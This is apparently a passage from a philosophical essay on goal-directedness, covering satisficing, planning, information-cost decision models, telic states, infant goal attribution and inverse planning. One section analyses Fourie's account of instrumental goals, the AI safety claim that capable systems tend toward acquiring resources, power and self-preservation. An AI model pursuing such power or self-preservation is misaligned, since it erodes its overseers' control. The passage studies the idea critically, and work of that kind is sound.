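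The error cannot consist only of incoordination. If the infant looks at B and reaches for A, the looking and the reaching conflict, but the conflict does not show which is wrong. The reaching is wrong because the infant wants the toy and the toy is at B. Barandiaran and Rama would agree, since they treat both movements as means to the goal of getting the toy. But then this goal sets the standard, and its authority is supposed to come from the infant's need to maintain its own organisation, which missing one toy hardly threatens.

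Human goals can be even more remote. A novelist may spend her last year writing a book to be published after her death. If the publisher loses the manuscript after she dies, her plan has failed, but there is no organisation left to maintain. A defender could say that writing the book sustained her identity while she lived. This may explain why she wrote it, but writing it would have sustained her identity equally well if the plan had been bound to fail.

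Nahas (2025) makes a related complaint in *Organisms as Agents*, that accounts of this type concentrate on how purpose is physically realised and so take too narrow a view of what we learn from teleological explanations. Nahas starts instead from the observable fact that organisms pursue a way of life, which unifies their many goal-directed activities.

### Ends that come from makers and users

Error seems easier to explain in artefacts. A thermostat that sticks at 30 °C has gone wrong because the householder set it to 20 °C and the manufacturer intended it to follow the setting.

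An artefact's purpose can change from the one its maker gave it, though. Haidemariam notes in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* that business software and digital infrastructure routinely drift from their original purposes as organisations find other uses for them. But someone can misuse a thing without changing its function. A screwdriver that bends when its owner uses it to open a tin of paint has failed to do what he wanted, but it is not defective as a screwdriver.

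Nahas argues that if a knife has a function only because it contributes to some agent's goal, we cannot explain what a goal is by comparing agents to knives, since understanding the knife already requires the agent's goals. This is a good objection to treating organisms as if they were designed. It does not show that an artefact could never have a goal of its own, because an artefact's behaviour might one day meet whatever conditions make an organism an agent.

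Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies the design account to machines that learn. She distinguishes a machine that merely runs without human intervention from one that pursues goals in changing circumstances, and she grants the second a minimal kind of agency. But she argues that people set its goals through research and design, and that any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals that help it do what it was designed for. Even if engineers built artificial organisms that could reproduce, she thinks we would explain their offspring by the goals of the research project. For instance, the project might have used reproduction because it was cheaper than making each generation from scratch.

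Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. This policy is sensible because the designers aim to encourage people to seek help, but a list of the program's computations would not show that reason.

Popa's larger concern is responsibility. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm through behaviour nobody programmed or could have predicted, there may be no one to hold responsible. Popa thinks this gap in responsibility appears only if we forget the human goals behind the machine. If a Mars rover learns a new way to explore and falls into a hole, it has failed at the exploration its engineers built it for, and they should improve the design. If a toy robot learns to run around and injures a child, it may have been entertaining the child as intended, but it has broken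 a safety standard that its designers should have built in.

### Did the network fail?

The four accounts imply different verdicts on the simulated mouse that learned to head for the north-east corner and still goes there after the experimenter moves the cheese. Suppose a neural network controls the mouse, and if we put a wall in its way, the mouse goes round it and reaches the corner.

Wright and the selected-effects theorists were mainly concerned with organisms and ordinary artefacts. Haidemariam thinks that historical theories carry over "only imperfectly" to artificial systems, because engineers control the selection. Still, training resembles selection because it keeps changes that led to more reward, although it usually alters one network instead of letting some copies outnumber others. If we count it as selection, the history is ambiguous. The network's tendency to go north-east is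 there because it led to the cheese, which suggests that the mouse has failed. But it led to the cheese only by leading to the corner, and in training the mouse never reached one without the other. A defender of historical theories could reply that the cheese triggered the reward and would have done so anywhere. That favours calling the walk a failure, but the resulting goal doesn't explain the mouse's detour round the wall.

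Bedau counts some artefacts as goal-directed because they benefit people, as a steam engine with a governor benefits its users. By extension, finding the cheese could be a goal if it is useful to the experimenter. Going to an empty corner is useful to no one, so it would be a goal only if the network had interests of its own. Bedau thinks that people, animals and even plants have interests, and that sticks and stones do not, but he gives no test for whether a network does.

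Barandiaran and Rama accept that an artefact can be goal-directed towards ends that its designers or users assign to it, but deny that it is "genuinely teleological", because failing makes no difference to its continued existence. On this view, our mouse has failed the experimenter without making an error of its own. Its failures during training did change the network's weights. But a living mouse needs food to survive, whereas the weights would remain on a disk indefinitely whether or not the simulated mouse ever ate. A program that had to earn the money to pay for its own computing would be harder to classify.

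On Popa's view, the mouse has plainly failed, because the designers wanted it to reach the cheese.

Many people would rather say that the mouse has successfully pursued the wrong goal. None of the four accounts easily allows this. We judge the mouse's success by the end-state its behaviour is persistently directed towards, but we judge whether that end-state is wrong by what the experimenter wanted. We seem to need both standards, one to identify the goal and the other to assess it.

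### Machines that revise their goals

Haidemariam argues that some artificial systems have purposes that do not come entirely from their designers. The proposal is called "synthetic teleology", and it means an engineered capacity to represent, pursue and revise goals through repeated self-evaluation. Its central equation is:

G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ(t), E(t))

The function f produces the system's next goal from four inputs. G(t) is the system's goal at time t, and S(t) is its representation of its circumstances, such as search results or the contents of its memory. Δ(t) is the discrepancy between the goal and those circumstances, and E(t) stands for constraints, such as safety rules, budgets and users' preferences. Other equations describe how the system plans from its current goal and circumstances, and how its actions change the circumstances. An ordinary feedback device reduces the discrepancy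 by acting, but this system can also reduce it by changing the goal.

Haidemariam illustrates this with a program that has to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the literature and finds little on finance, so the discrepancy is high. Given this discrepancy and the constraints of time and relevance, the program changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI in general with a section on finance.

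The equation does not distinguish good revisions from bad ones. Consider an air conditioner with a goal of 20 °C in a room at 10 °C. If f always leaves the goal unchanged, the equation describes an ordinary thermostat. If f always sets the goal to the present temperature, the goal drops to 10 °C and the discrepancy disappears at once. That machine can never fail for longer than a moment, so it has the same defect as the pebble and the steam. Haidemariam's requirement that f keep the system's goals "coherent" as conditions change does not rule this machine out, because a goal that always matches the present temperature is coherent.

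Haidemariam could rule this out with the constraints, such as a requirement that the goal be between 18 °C and 22 °C, or with the higher-level goals that the article also suggests, which regulate lower ones. In either case, someone or something must supply the constraint or the highest goal. In the article's examples, the constraints include organisational policies and users' preferences, which come from people.

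The equation is a theoretical proposal, not an experimental result, and the journal published the article in January 2026 as "Hypothesis and Theory". The article uses the survey-writing program as an illustration, describing the discrepancy in words without calculating it. It proposes indicators of purposiveness, such as how well a system recovers from disturbances, as a basis for future empirical work. It also cites existing language-model agents that break tasks into parts and criticise their own output. These agents show that software can revise its plans, but not that the equation describes how it does so, or that the resulting goals belong to the software in any deeper sense than a thermostat's setting belongs to the thermostat.

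Popa would probably say that the survey program has only set itself a sub-goal. Strictly, the new survey replaces the old one and is not a means to it, but it may still be a means to giving the user something worth reading. If the user finds the result useless, it seems natural to say that the program revised its goal badly, and we are then judging the revision by the user's purpose.

The two views are closer than they first appear. Haidemariam calls a goal "intrinsic" if the system stores and regulates it internally, and accepts that designers provide the starting point. Popa asks where the goal came from. A goal can be intrinsic in Haidemariam's sense and still come from somebody else, just as a child whose parents made her take up the violin may later practise without prompting. Popa therefore needs a reason to treat design differently from upbringing. She says that only human adults,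 in the more advanced forms of agency, pursue goals of their own, but that is close to what she has to prove.

To support her claim about sub-goals, Popa relied on a 2019 review for evidence that machines did not yet identify their own goals, but that review predates today's language-model agents. More importantly, the mouse did not need to set a goal deliberately to acquire an end that serves nobody's purpose. Going to the empty corner is not a sub-goal of reaching the cheese. Popa can still hold the experimenter responsible for where the mouse went, but the experimenter's goal does not explain why the mouse went there.

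## How limited resources shape goals

A traveller crossing a desert cannot compare every possible route, so she may make it her goal to reach the next well by nightfall. She will also need to find water, whether she is looking for gold, for her brother or for the way out. Limited resources shape both goals. The first comes from her limited ability to plan ahead, and the second from the scarcity of water in the desert. If she could plan the whole crossing in an instant, she could do without the first goal, but she would still need to find water.

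### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to the usual picture of a rational chooser, who can value every possible outcome and work out which option leads to the best one. He knew of no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limits on computation as a fixed part of the problem an organism faces, like its top running speed.

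Simon's main simplification is to classify outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Psychologists call this threshold an aspiration level, and searching until an option meets it became known as *satisficing*.

Calling both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory ignores the fact that $25,000 is better, but Simon points out that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, so that she never gets to compare them. Sorting prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may also be a fair approximation if each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. It also saves her from estimating what further searching would cost.

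Simon thought that chess players often choose moves in this way. Eight moves by each side can be played in about 10²⁴ ways, far too many to examine. A player can instead look for positions that are *clearly* won, and check whether a promising move leads to one however the opponent replies. When Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a game, he had to consider fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

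Satisficing changes what counts as failure. A seller who takes $16,000 when a later buyer would have paid $25,000 has missed a better price but has not failed at what she was trying to do. Aspiration levels tend to rise after success and fall after failure, but they cannot fall too readily. A seller who immediately lowered her level to whatever anyone offered could never fail, like the air conditioner that resets its goal to the present temperature.

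### Plans

The seller can use an aspiration level to decide when to stop looking, but she could still reopen the question every morning. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people have too little time to deliberate every time they act, so they settle some matters in advance by making plans.

Suppose that on Monday Nadia decides to visit her sister in Leeds on Saturday. Her plan is only partial, but it gives her a definite problem to solve, which is how to get there. It also rules out a dinner in London on Saturday evening, so she does not have to compare the dinner with the visit. And because she has already decided to go, she will not think the whole matter through again on Wednesday unless something important has changed.

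Bratman concluded that an intention is more than the combination of desire and belief that Davidson's theory of reasons seemed to offer. Nadia can want both the dinner and the visit, but she cannot rationally intend both if she knows they clash.

Nadia bought a train ticket on Thursday in order to get to Leeds. This explanation of her purchase is correct even though she did not consider on Thursday whether Leeds was the best place to spend Saturday. A person with unlimited time could reconsider everything on Thursday and would have much less use for such a settled goal.

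Plans sometimes make people do worse. A better invitation may arrive that Nadia would have accepted if she had thought about it. Bratman answers that we should judge her habits of reconsidering by how well they serve her in general, rather than by a single Saturday. Plans also seem to create reasons out of nothing. If Nadia had decided to rob a bank, her plan would require her to get a mask, but merely deciding on the robbery cannot have given her a good reason to get one. Bratman was aware of this problem, and held that plans provide a framework for weighing reasons and are not extra reasons themselves. This seems right, but it means that a plan can explain what someone does without justifying it.

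### The price of changing a policy

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put a price on deliberation. In their model, an agent starts with a default policy, *p*₀, which describes what it would do without thinking. Deliberation turns this into a new policy, *p*. The best new policy is the one that maximises

expected utility − (1/β) × D(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

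Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*(x)/*p*₀(x)) over the options x, weighted by *p*(x). It is zero if the new policy is the same as the default, and it grows as the agent concentrates on options it would rarely have chosen by default. The number β measures the agent's resources, and when it is large, changing the policy carries little penalty.

The divergence follows from assumptions about the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. Ortega and Braun assume that the amount needed depends only on how probable the remaining possibilities were, that less probable ones take more resources to reach, and that the amounts for successive steps add up. For example, singling out one of eight equally likely boxes takes three halvings, from eight to four to two to one, so it should take three times the resources of a single halving. Only a logarithm has these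 properties. Ortega and Braun also give a physical example, in which compressing a one-molecule gas into half its box at a constant temperature takes a fixed amount of work. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information in each case, but takes different amounts of work.

The policy that maximises this expression is

*p*(x) = *p*₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where U(x) is the utility of option x, and Z is the sum of *p*₀(x) e^(βU(x)) over all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, and the agent chooses each half the time by default. It then chooses the better one with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). At β = 1 this is 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, and at β = 3 it is 20.1/21.1, or about 95%.

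The agent's default behaviour also matters. The last column of this table is for an agent that, out of bad habit, chooses the worse option nine times in ten unless it thinks first.

| β | Better option chosen, even default | Better option chosen, bad habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent with β = 1 does best by choosing the better option 73% of the time. This yields a utility of 0.73, less a penalty of 0.11 for changing its policy, which leaves 0.62. Choosing the better option every time would yield a utility of 1, but the penalty would be ln 2, or 0.69, leaving 0.31. Keeping the even default would incur no penalty and yield 0.5.

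In this model, an agent can often choose the worse option even if it has no other goal, because choosing correctly every time would take more resources than it is worth. Researchers also use the model's choice rule to score how well a proposed goal explains behaviour. But the rule depends only on the product of β (the agent's resources) and U (how much it values each option), so an agent that cares half as much and has twice the resources makes the same choices.

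Ortega and Braun connect their model to satisficing by imagining someone who draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps the highest number seen. If the balls run from 1 to 10, one draw yields 5.5 on average, two yield 7.15, three yield 7.98 and four yield 8.47. If each draw also takes 0.5 off the final score, it is best to stop after three, because the fourth adds slightly less than 0.5. The number of draws plays a similar role to β. Ortega and Braun prove that choices made this way and choices in their model become alike as the number of draws grows. This is a fairly weak result, since in both cases the agent ends up almost certain to choose the best option.

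An old objection to treating satisficing as the best use of limited resources is that it leads to a regress. Finding the best policy after accounting for the resources used to find it is harder than just finding the best policy. An agent that tried to solve the harder problem would have to account for the resources used in solving that too, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent must not reason about its own limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and the formula is an observer's description of the result. This avoids the regress, but they also say that the person at the urn stops when he feels that another draw is not worth the effort, which sounds like reasoning about limits. Perhaps a feeling can stop the search without any calculation. Otherwise someone else, such as an engineer, has to set the number of draws in advance.

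### States that depend on the goal

Ortega and Braun take the options and their utilities as given. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that an agent's goal also determines which situations the agent should tell apart. A standard reinforcement learner has a state representation, which describes its situation, and a reward function, which evaluates that situation. The designer usually fixes the state representation first and adds the reward function afterwards. Amir and colleagues trace this separation to Hume's contrast between "is" and "ought".

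Amir and colleagues think that living agents' goals develop together with how they represent the world. Someone who wants to cross a busy road needs to notice where the crossing is and whether the signal is green. If she wants a taxi instead, she needs to notice which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking, not because of some underlying similarity.

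A mug holds water and a sieve does not, whatever anyone wants. The theory can accommodate this because it includes physical limits on how an agent can usefully sort its experiences. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) acknowledges that the framework also assumes a fixed set of possible observations and actions, though it suggests that goals may shape these too. As it stands, the theory has a small descriptive part that does not depend on the goal, and everything else is built from that part.

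The formal version starts from *experiences*, which are sequences of observations and actions. A mouse might smell cheese, turn left, bump into a wall and turn back. The mouse's policy and its environment together determine a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a preference relation that ranks any two of these distributions, either placing one above the other or treating them as equally good. Distributions that are equally good belong to the same *telic state*.

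Suppose you want to walk to the park and there are six routes. If you care only about getting there, all six belong to one telic state, and you don't need to distinguish between them. If you also want coffee on the way, they divide into two telic states: the routes that pass your favourite café and those that don't. You now have a reason to represent the same streets differently.

This division depends on consistent preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, those preferences do not rank the three. Amir and colleagues (2023) suggest that such patterns in human choices may come from random variation in the experiences people sample.

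Another problem is that the paper's rule for agents that cannot detect small differences does not sort policies into separate classes. Under this rule, two distributions are equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold, ε. If ε is 10 percentage points, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time is equivalent to one that succeeds 58% of the time, which is equivalent to a third that succeeds 66% of the time, but the first and third are not equivalent. Fixed cut-off points would create separate classes, and the paper's worked example uses them.

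### Telic distance

The theory also measures how far a policy is from a telic state. The *telic distance* is the smallest divergence between any distribution in that state and the distribution the policy now produces:

R = min D(P ‖ P_π), taken over all P in the telic state

Suppose a mouse finds the cheese on half its runs, and a telic state contains distributions in which it finds the cheese on 90% of them. If we consider only success and failure, the mouse is about 0.53 bits from the telic state. A mouse that already succeeds on 80% of its runs is about 0.05 bits from it.

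Sanov's theorem, a result in probability theory, explains why R is a sensible measure. As the number of runs grows, the chance that they will look, by luck, as though they came from the telic state shrinks exponentially at a rate set by R. For the first mouse, each extra run multiplies that chance by roughly 0.7. Learning means adjusting the policy to make R smaller. R has the same form as Ortega and Braun's cost, so the same measure can describe both how far an agent is from its goal and how large a change of policy its resources allow.

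### When a target moves out of reach

A goal can be too far away for an agent with limited resources to reach. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, illustrate this with an agent that starts at 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. Its goal is to end within 1 unit of a target at 2 and to avoid the region within 1 unit of −2. They compare the agent to a rodent in a corridor with food in one part and an air puff in another.

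The agent's policy consists of the mean, μ, and standard deviation of its steps. By default μ is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the agent is equally likely to end up in the left-hand or right-hand region. A policy belongs to the right-hand telic state if it makes the agent at least 10 percentage points more likely to end in the right-hand region than in the left-hand one. Policies that favour the left by at least that margin form another telic state, and the rest form the default state. The agent can change its policy by at most 1 bit per time step.

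The printed formulas compare the targets with the total distance covered in 30 steps. The example does not work on that reading, because the agent can reach the right-hand state using less than 0.2 bits even after the target moves. The reported result follows if the targets refer to the *average* distance per step, as the calculation below assumes.

If the agent keeps the standard deviation at 1, changing the average step to μ takes about 0.72μ² bits. The near edge of the right-hand region is at 1, and to have a one-in-ten chance of getting past it the agent needs a μ of about 0.77. This takes 0.42 bits, which is within its limit. When the target moves from 2 to 2.5, the near edge moves to 1.5, and the agent needs a μ of about 1.27, which takes 1.16 bits. Letting the steps vary more widely reduces this only to 1.12 bits, which is still over the limit, so the agent can no longer reach the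 right-hand state.

The learning algorithm responds by creating an intermediate goal. It finds a policy on the way to the right-hand state that is still within 1 bit, which in this simplified version has a μ of about 1.18. It then forms a new telic state around that policy and ranks it above the default state but below the right-hand one. The agent adopts this policy as its new default, from which it can reach the right-hand state. Adding the new state also shifts the boundary of the right-hand one, but the boundary stays within range.

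Amir and colleagues call a set of telic states *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach every one of them from its default policy in a finite number of changes, each within the agent's limit. But by this definition the original set was already controllable, because the agent could have moved to a μ of 1.18 and then to 1.27 without any intermediate goal.

The agent lacked a reason to make the first change. A policy with a μ of 1.18 originally belonged to the default state, so the agent did not prefer it to staying as it was. The intermediate goal makes the halfway policy better than the default. The algorithm, unlike the definition, counts a change only if it takes the agent into a new telic state. Likewise, the desert traveller could walk past the well without making it her goal, but having that goal lets her count reaching it as progress.

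Reaching the right-hand telic state is not the same as reaching the target, since an agent in that state may miss the target nine times in ten. Amir and colleagues find that finer-grained representations are generally more controllable. If the agent could detect a margin of 1 percentage point instead of 10, it could get into the right-hand state with a μ of about 1.08, which would take 0.83 bits, and it would need no intermediate goal. The state would be easier to reach because a much smaller chance of success would qualify.

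### Choosing a goal without another goal

Amir and colleagues hope to explain where goals come from. If an agent's goals determine what it values, it seems unable to use those values to choose its goals. It could choose them using higher-order preferences, but then it would need still higher ones to choose those, and so on. They suggest the agent can stop this regress by choosing goals according to the telic states those goals produce, because some properties of telic states are arguably desirable for any goal. Telic-controllability is their main candidate. At the start of a chess game, for instance, checkmate is too distant to guide a player's moves, so she does better to aim at developing her pieces and controlling the centre.

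The chess example is convincing, but it does not explain how an agent could come to have its first goal. The player wants to control the centre because she already wants to win. Similarly, the algorithm takes the agent's current goal as an input and puts the intermediate state between the default and something the agent already prefers. This explains only how an agent can revise a goal that it cannot yet pursue effectively.

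Controllability is also probably not desirable for every goal. A controllable agent can reach all its telic states, including those it wants to avoid. A recovering alcoholic may give his car keys to a friend so that he cannot get to a bar. He might want to keep his options open if he expected his goals to change, but he is guarding against that change.

Controllability also gives the wrong answer if it is the only criterion. An agent that is indifferent to everything has just one telic state and is already in it, so its representation is perfectly controllable. Amir and colleagues add that an agent with limited resources would prefer a simple representation, and this one is as simple as possible. But the agent has escaped the regress only by having no goals. The 2024 paper says that agents should prefer controllable goals "all else being equal", which rules out indifference only if something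 other than controllability makes one goal better than another. We would then need to know what that is, which is the original question again.

The regress can still stop if evolution or an engineer builds an agent that favours controllable goals without asking why, much as Ortega and Braun's agent searches without considering its limits. But a built-in preference for warmth or sugar would stop the regress just as well, so controllability has no advantage here.

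The evidence for the framework comes from very simple tasks. The navigation example is a calculation about an agent with two adjustable numbers, and it does not show that any animal or large learning system forms intermediate goals in this way. The 2025 paper predicts that agents using telic states will learn long tasks with rare rewards faster than conventional reinforcement learners, but does not test this prediction.

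The 2023 paper uses data from real rats, which smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for a sugary liquid. One well gave more liquid than the other or gave it sooner, and the difference changed from one block of trials to the next. Amir and colleagues described a rat's goal by three weights, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and looked for the weights that best matched each rat's record. The weights for amount and delay were larger than those of simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight for side was not.

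This shows less than it seems to, because the method chooses the weights that maximise a simple weighted sum, and those weights are always proportional to the average differences in the record. So the result restates that the rats got large amounts of sugar and short delays more often than they would have by choosing at random. Few people would doubt that rats like to get more sugar and get it sooner, and the study does not test telic-controllability.

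### What scarcity makes necessary

The desert traveller needs water however well she can plan. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) uses Aristotle's idea of necessity "on a hypothesis" to argue that artificial systems have needs of this kind. AI safety researchers have long suggested that capable systems with very different final goals would all find it useful to acquire resources, gain power and preserve themselves. They call these *instrumental goals*, and Fourie asks what sort of thing such a goal is.

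Fourie regards an AI system as a complicated artefact whose ends people impose by designing, training and using it. Once someone decides to make a bed, it has to be stable and roughly level, although nothing in the nature of wood requires this. Similarly, if training rewards a system for planning far ahead and people then use it where resources are limited, acquiring resources "can become hypothetically necessary". A system that pursues resources in these conditions is not malfunctioning, even if nobody gave it that goal.

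The argument needs at least three premises:

1. The system has an end that it pursues over a long period.
2. It cannot achieve that end without acquiring more resources.
3. It will do what its end requires.

Suppose a delivery robot starts with a full battery and uses 2% of it on each parcel. If its goal is to deliver forty parcels, it needs 80% of a full charge, so it has no need to acquire anything. If its goal is to deliver sixty, it needs 120%, and the second premise begins to look true.

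Even then, the robot may not have to recharge, because it could find a shorter route or hand some parcels to another robot. Strictly, it needs to do at least one of these things. Similarly, a house needs something strong enough to hold up the roof, but that doesn't have to be bricks. Fourie first calls certain means "necessary" but later calls them "instrumentally effective", which is a weaker claim. Recharging may be the most effective means, and this may be enough to make it common, but it isn't hypothetically necessary in Aristotle's sense.

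How many resources a system needs also depends on how demanding its goal is. A satisficing goal can limit this need where a maximising goal does not. For example, a robot that has to deliver sixty parcels needs at most one extra charge, but if it has to deliver as many parcels as it can, it needs every charge that allows another delivery.

The third premise is the weakest. Aristotle's saw must be made of iron to cut, but a wooden saw does not turn into an iron one because cutting requires it; it cuts badly. Similarly, a robot that needs to recharge may run out of power. Something must connect what the goal requires with what the robot does, such as an ability to plan, or training in which robots that recharged earned more reward.

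The robot's limits affect how it responds to scarcity. Suppose recharging gives the robot 1 more unit of utility than carrying on, but its default policy is to recharge only 1% of the time. By Ortega and Braun's rule, where a higher β means more resources for deliberation, it will recharge about 3% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 10. Recharging is equally useful in both cases, but the robot reliably does it only when it has ample resources for deliberation. This supports the common view that instrumental goals matter more in more capable systems, though the numbers are only an illustration.

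The first premise requires the system to have an end, but the argument holds wherever that end comes from. Fourie accepts that hypothetical necessity applies to living things as well as artefacts. The simulated mouse that heads for the north-east corner needs a clear path to that corner, although nobody meant to give it that end. So the argument hardly depends on the claim that all of an AI system's ends come from people. The claim could even mislead designers if it encouraged them to work out a system's needs from the end they intended rather than the one it actually pursues.

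Fourie adds that some instrumental goals arise by accident, when separate chains of causes happen to meet. This stretches the word "goal". If a robot's navigation fails and it comes to rest on a charging plate, it gains power, but it did not go there for that purpose. Aristotle gives a similar example of a man who went out on other business and happened to get his money back.

Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features to manage rather than faults that engineers can eliminate. This is reasonable if the end, the planning period and the surroundings stay the same, since together they create the need for such goals. But the need disappears when one of these conditions is removed, and Fourie's suggestion of shortening the period over which systems plan relies on this. If the robot plans for one shift at a time, and someone gives it a full battery and forty parcels at the start of each,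 it has no need to recharge for next week's deliveries.

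## Inferring a goal from behaviour

To work out what a delivery robot will need, we have to know which goal it is actually pursuing, and often we can find out only by watching what it does. People routinely infer each other's goals this way. If a man walks to a bakery, finds it shut and walks on to another, we conclude that he wants bread, although we have only seen him walk. Psychologists have looked for early forms of this ability in infants, and computer scientists have expressed the reasoning as a calculation. Both approaches rely on an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals, and it is hard to see how behaviour alone could justify that assumption.

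### The teleological stance

Asked why the chicken crossed the road, one could answer that it crossed to get to the other side, or that it wanted to be on the other side. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, point out that although these answers sound interchangeable, the first cites an outcome and the second cites a state of the chicken's mind. They argue that infants start with explanations of the first kind, and they call this way of interpreting behaviour the "teleological stance".

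An observer who explains behaviour teleologically connects an action, an end-state and the physical constraints on the agent, such as walls. Under Csibra and Gergely's principle of rational action, the end-state explains the action only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it within those constraints, which in practice usually means the most efficient way. The observer can then infer any one of the three from the other two. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese. If we know where the cheese and the walls are, we can predict the mouse's path. If we know the path and the walls, we can guess where the cheese is, and if we know the path and where the cheese is, we can guess that a detour goes round a wall we can't see.

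An observer taking the teleological stance needs only the facts as she sees them, much as Stout explains Boris's trip to the shop by the state of his finances. She does not have to think about beliefs or desires, unlike in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's better-known "intentional stance".

Like Stout's theory, the stance has trouble explaining actions based on mistakes. If the observer knows that someone has taken the cheese away, she cannot justify the mouse's trip by the facts. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children deal with such cases by adding "fictional" facts, such as cheese that is still in its place, and locating them in the agent's mind. They compare this to mathematicians introducing imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. On this account, a belief is a fictional constraint and a desire is a fictional end-state, and children still use the same principle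 of rational action.

### The jumping circle

In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues tested 12-month-olds with a computer animation. A small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had grown used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed them two new events. In one, the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

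Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. If these infants had remembered only how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them, because they had never seen it. Instead they looked longer at the familiar jump. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, add that the straight path did not revive the infants' interest. They also report that 9-month-olds responded the same way but 6-month-olds did not.

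To check whether infants just like watching jumps, the experimenters showed other infants an animation in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle, so the circle jumped over nothing from the start. These infants then saw the same two test events and looked about equally long at both. So the first group's reaction depended on having seen the jump get the circle past an obstacle.

Infants also seem able to infer a goal they have not seen achieved. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes an animation in which a big ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap, the big ball goes around, and both leave the screen before the big ball catches up. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. When they extended the scene and the small ball stopped, infants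 looked longer if the big ball went past the small one than if it stopped beside it.

Psychologists disagree about what these results mean. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accept that the infants attributed a goal to the circle but deny that they judged it to be rational. They think infants expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements suitably, turning right when its target moves right and not jumping when there is nothing to jump over. Both sides therefore predict the straight path. They could disagree about a ball that jumps much higher than it needs to, or turns two somersaults on the way over. Premack and Premack say that no theory yet predicts whether infants would attribute a goal to such a ball.

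An experiment by Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville, which Csibra also describes, gives some support to the idea that infants use efficiency to infer goals. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out a toy. When the toys changed places, the infants seemed to expect the hand to go to the other box, where that toy now was. Infants who had seen the hand open a box while the toy lay in front of it did not form this expectation. The hand moved in the same way for both groups, but opening the box was necessary to get the toy only in what the first group saw.

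Liu and Spelke (2017) consider a simpler explanation, that infants only expect goal-directed movement to look a certain way, for example to run along a flat surface. The simplest version does not fit the 1995 control, because it predicts that those infants would also be surprised by the jump. A more complicated version might allow for obstacles, but it would then be close to a principle of efficiency.

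The evidence from imitation is weaker. Gergely and his colleagues had an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. When the adult's hands were free, 75% of the infants later used their own heads. When she was holding a blanket round her shoulders, only 27% did, and the rest used their hands. They concluded that infants copy an odd action only if nothing about the adult's situation explains it. (Three of the 30 infants tested did not return for the second visit. The paper reports groups of 13 and 14 for the rest, but its percentages and test statistic fit groups of 12 and 15.) In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) think the blanket distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surrounding objects were, they got the opposite of what Gergely's explanation predicts.

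In *Does the understanding of complex dynamic events at 10 months predict vocabulary development?*, Durrant, Jessop and colleagues (2020) tested 78 infants on a task in which a box kept approaching one of two objects and then switched to the other. The infants showed no sign of understanding that the box had a goal, although younger infants had shown such signs in an earlier study. This task involves no obstacle, so the result does not contradict the finding with the jumping circle. Durrant and colleagues also doubt that looking times reliably measure what an individual infant knows.

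### Planning in reverse

A planner starts with a goal and a set of surroundings and works out what to do. An observer can run this process in reverse by considering each possible goal, working out what an agent with that goal would probably do, and comparing the answers with what the agent did. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this idea into a model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). It uses Bayes' rule, which here takes the form

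P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

with every probability calculated for the surroundings the agent is in.

Suppose a mouse comes to a junction, and there is cheese either at A, on the left, or at B, on the right. The mouse can smell where the cheese is, but we cannot. Either turn leads to both places, because the passages join up further on. A is four steps away if the mouse turns left and six if it turns right, while B is six steps away by the left turn and four by the right. Each step reduces the mouse's utility by 1, and the mouse chooses by Ortega and Braun's rule with β = 1 and no default preference for either side. A mouse that is after cheese at A will then turn left with probability *e*⁻⁴/(*e*⁻⁴ + *e*⁻⁶), or 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a mouse that is after cheese at B.

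If we start out thinking that A and B are equally likely and the mouse turns left, then

P(A | left) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

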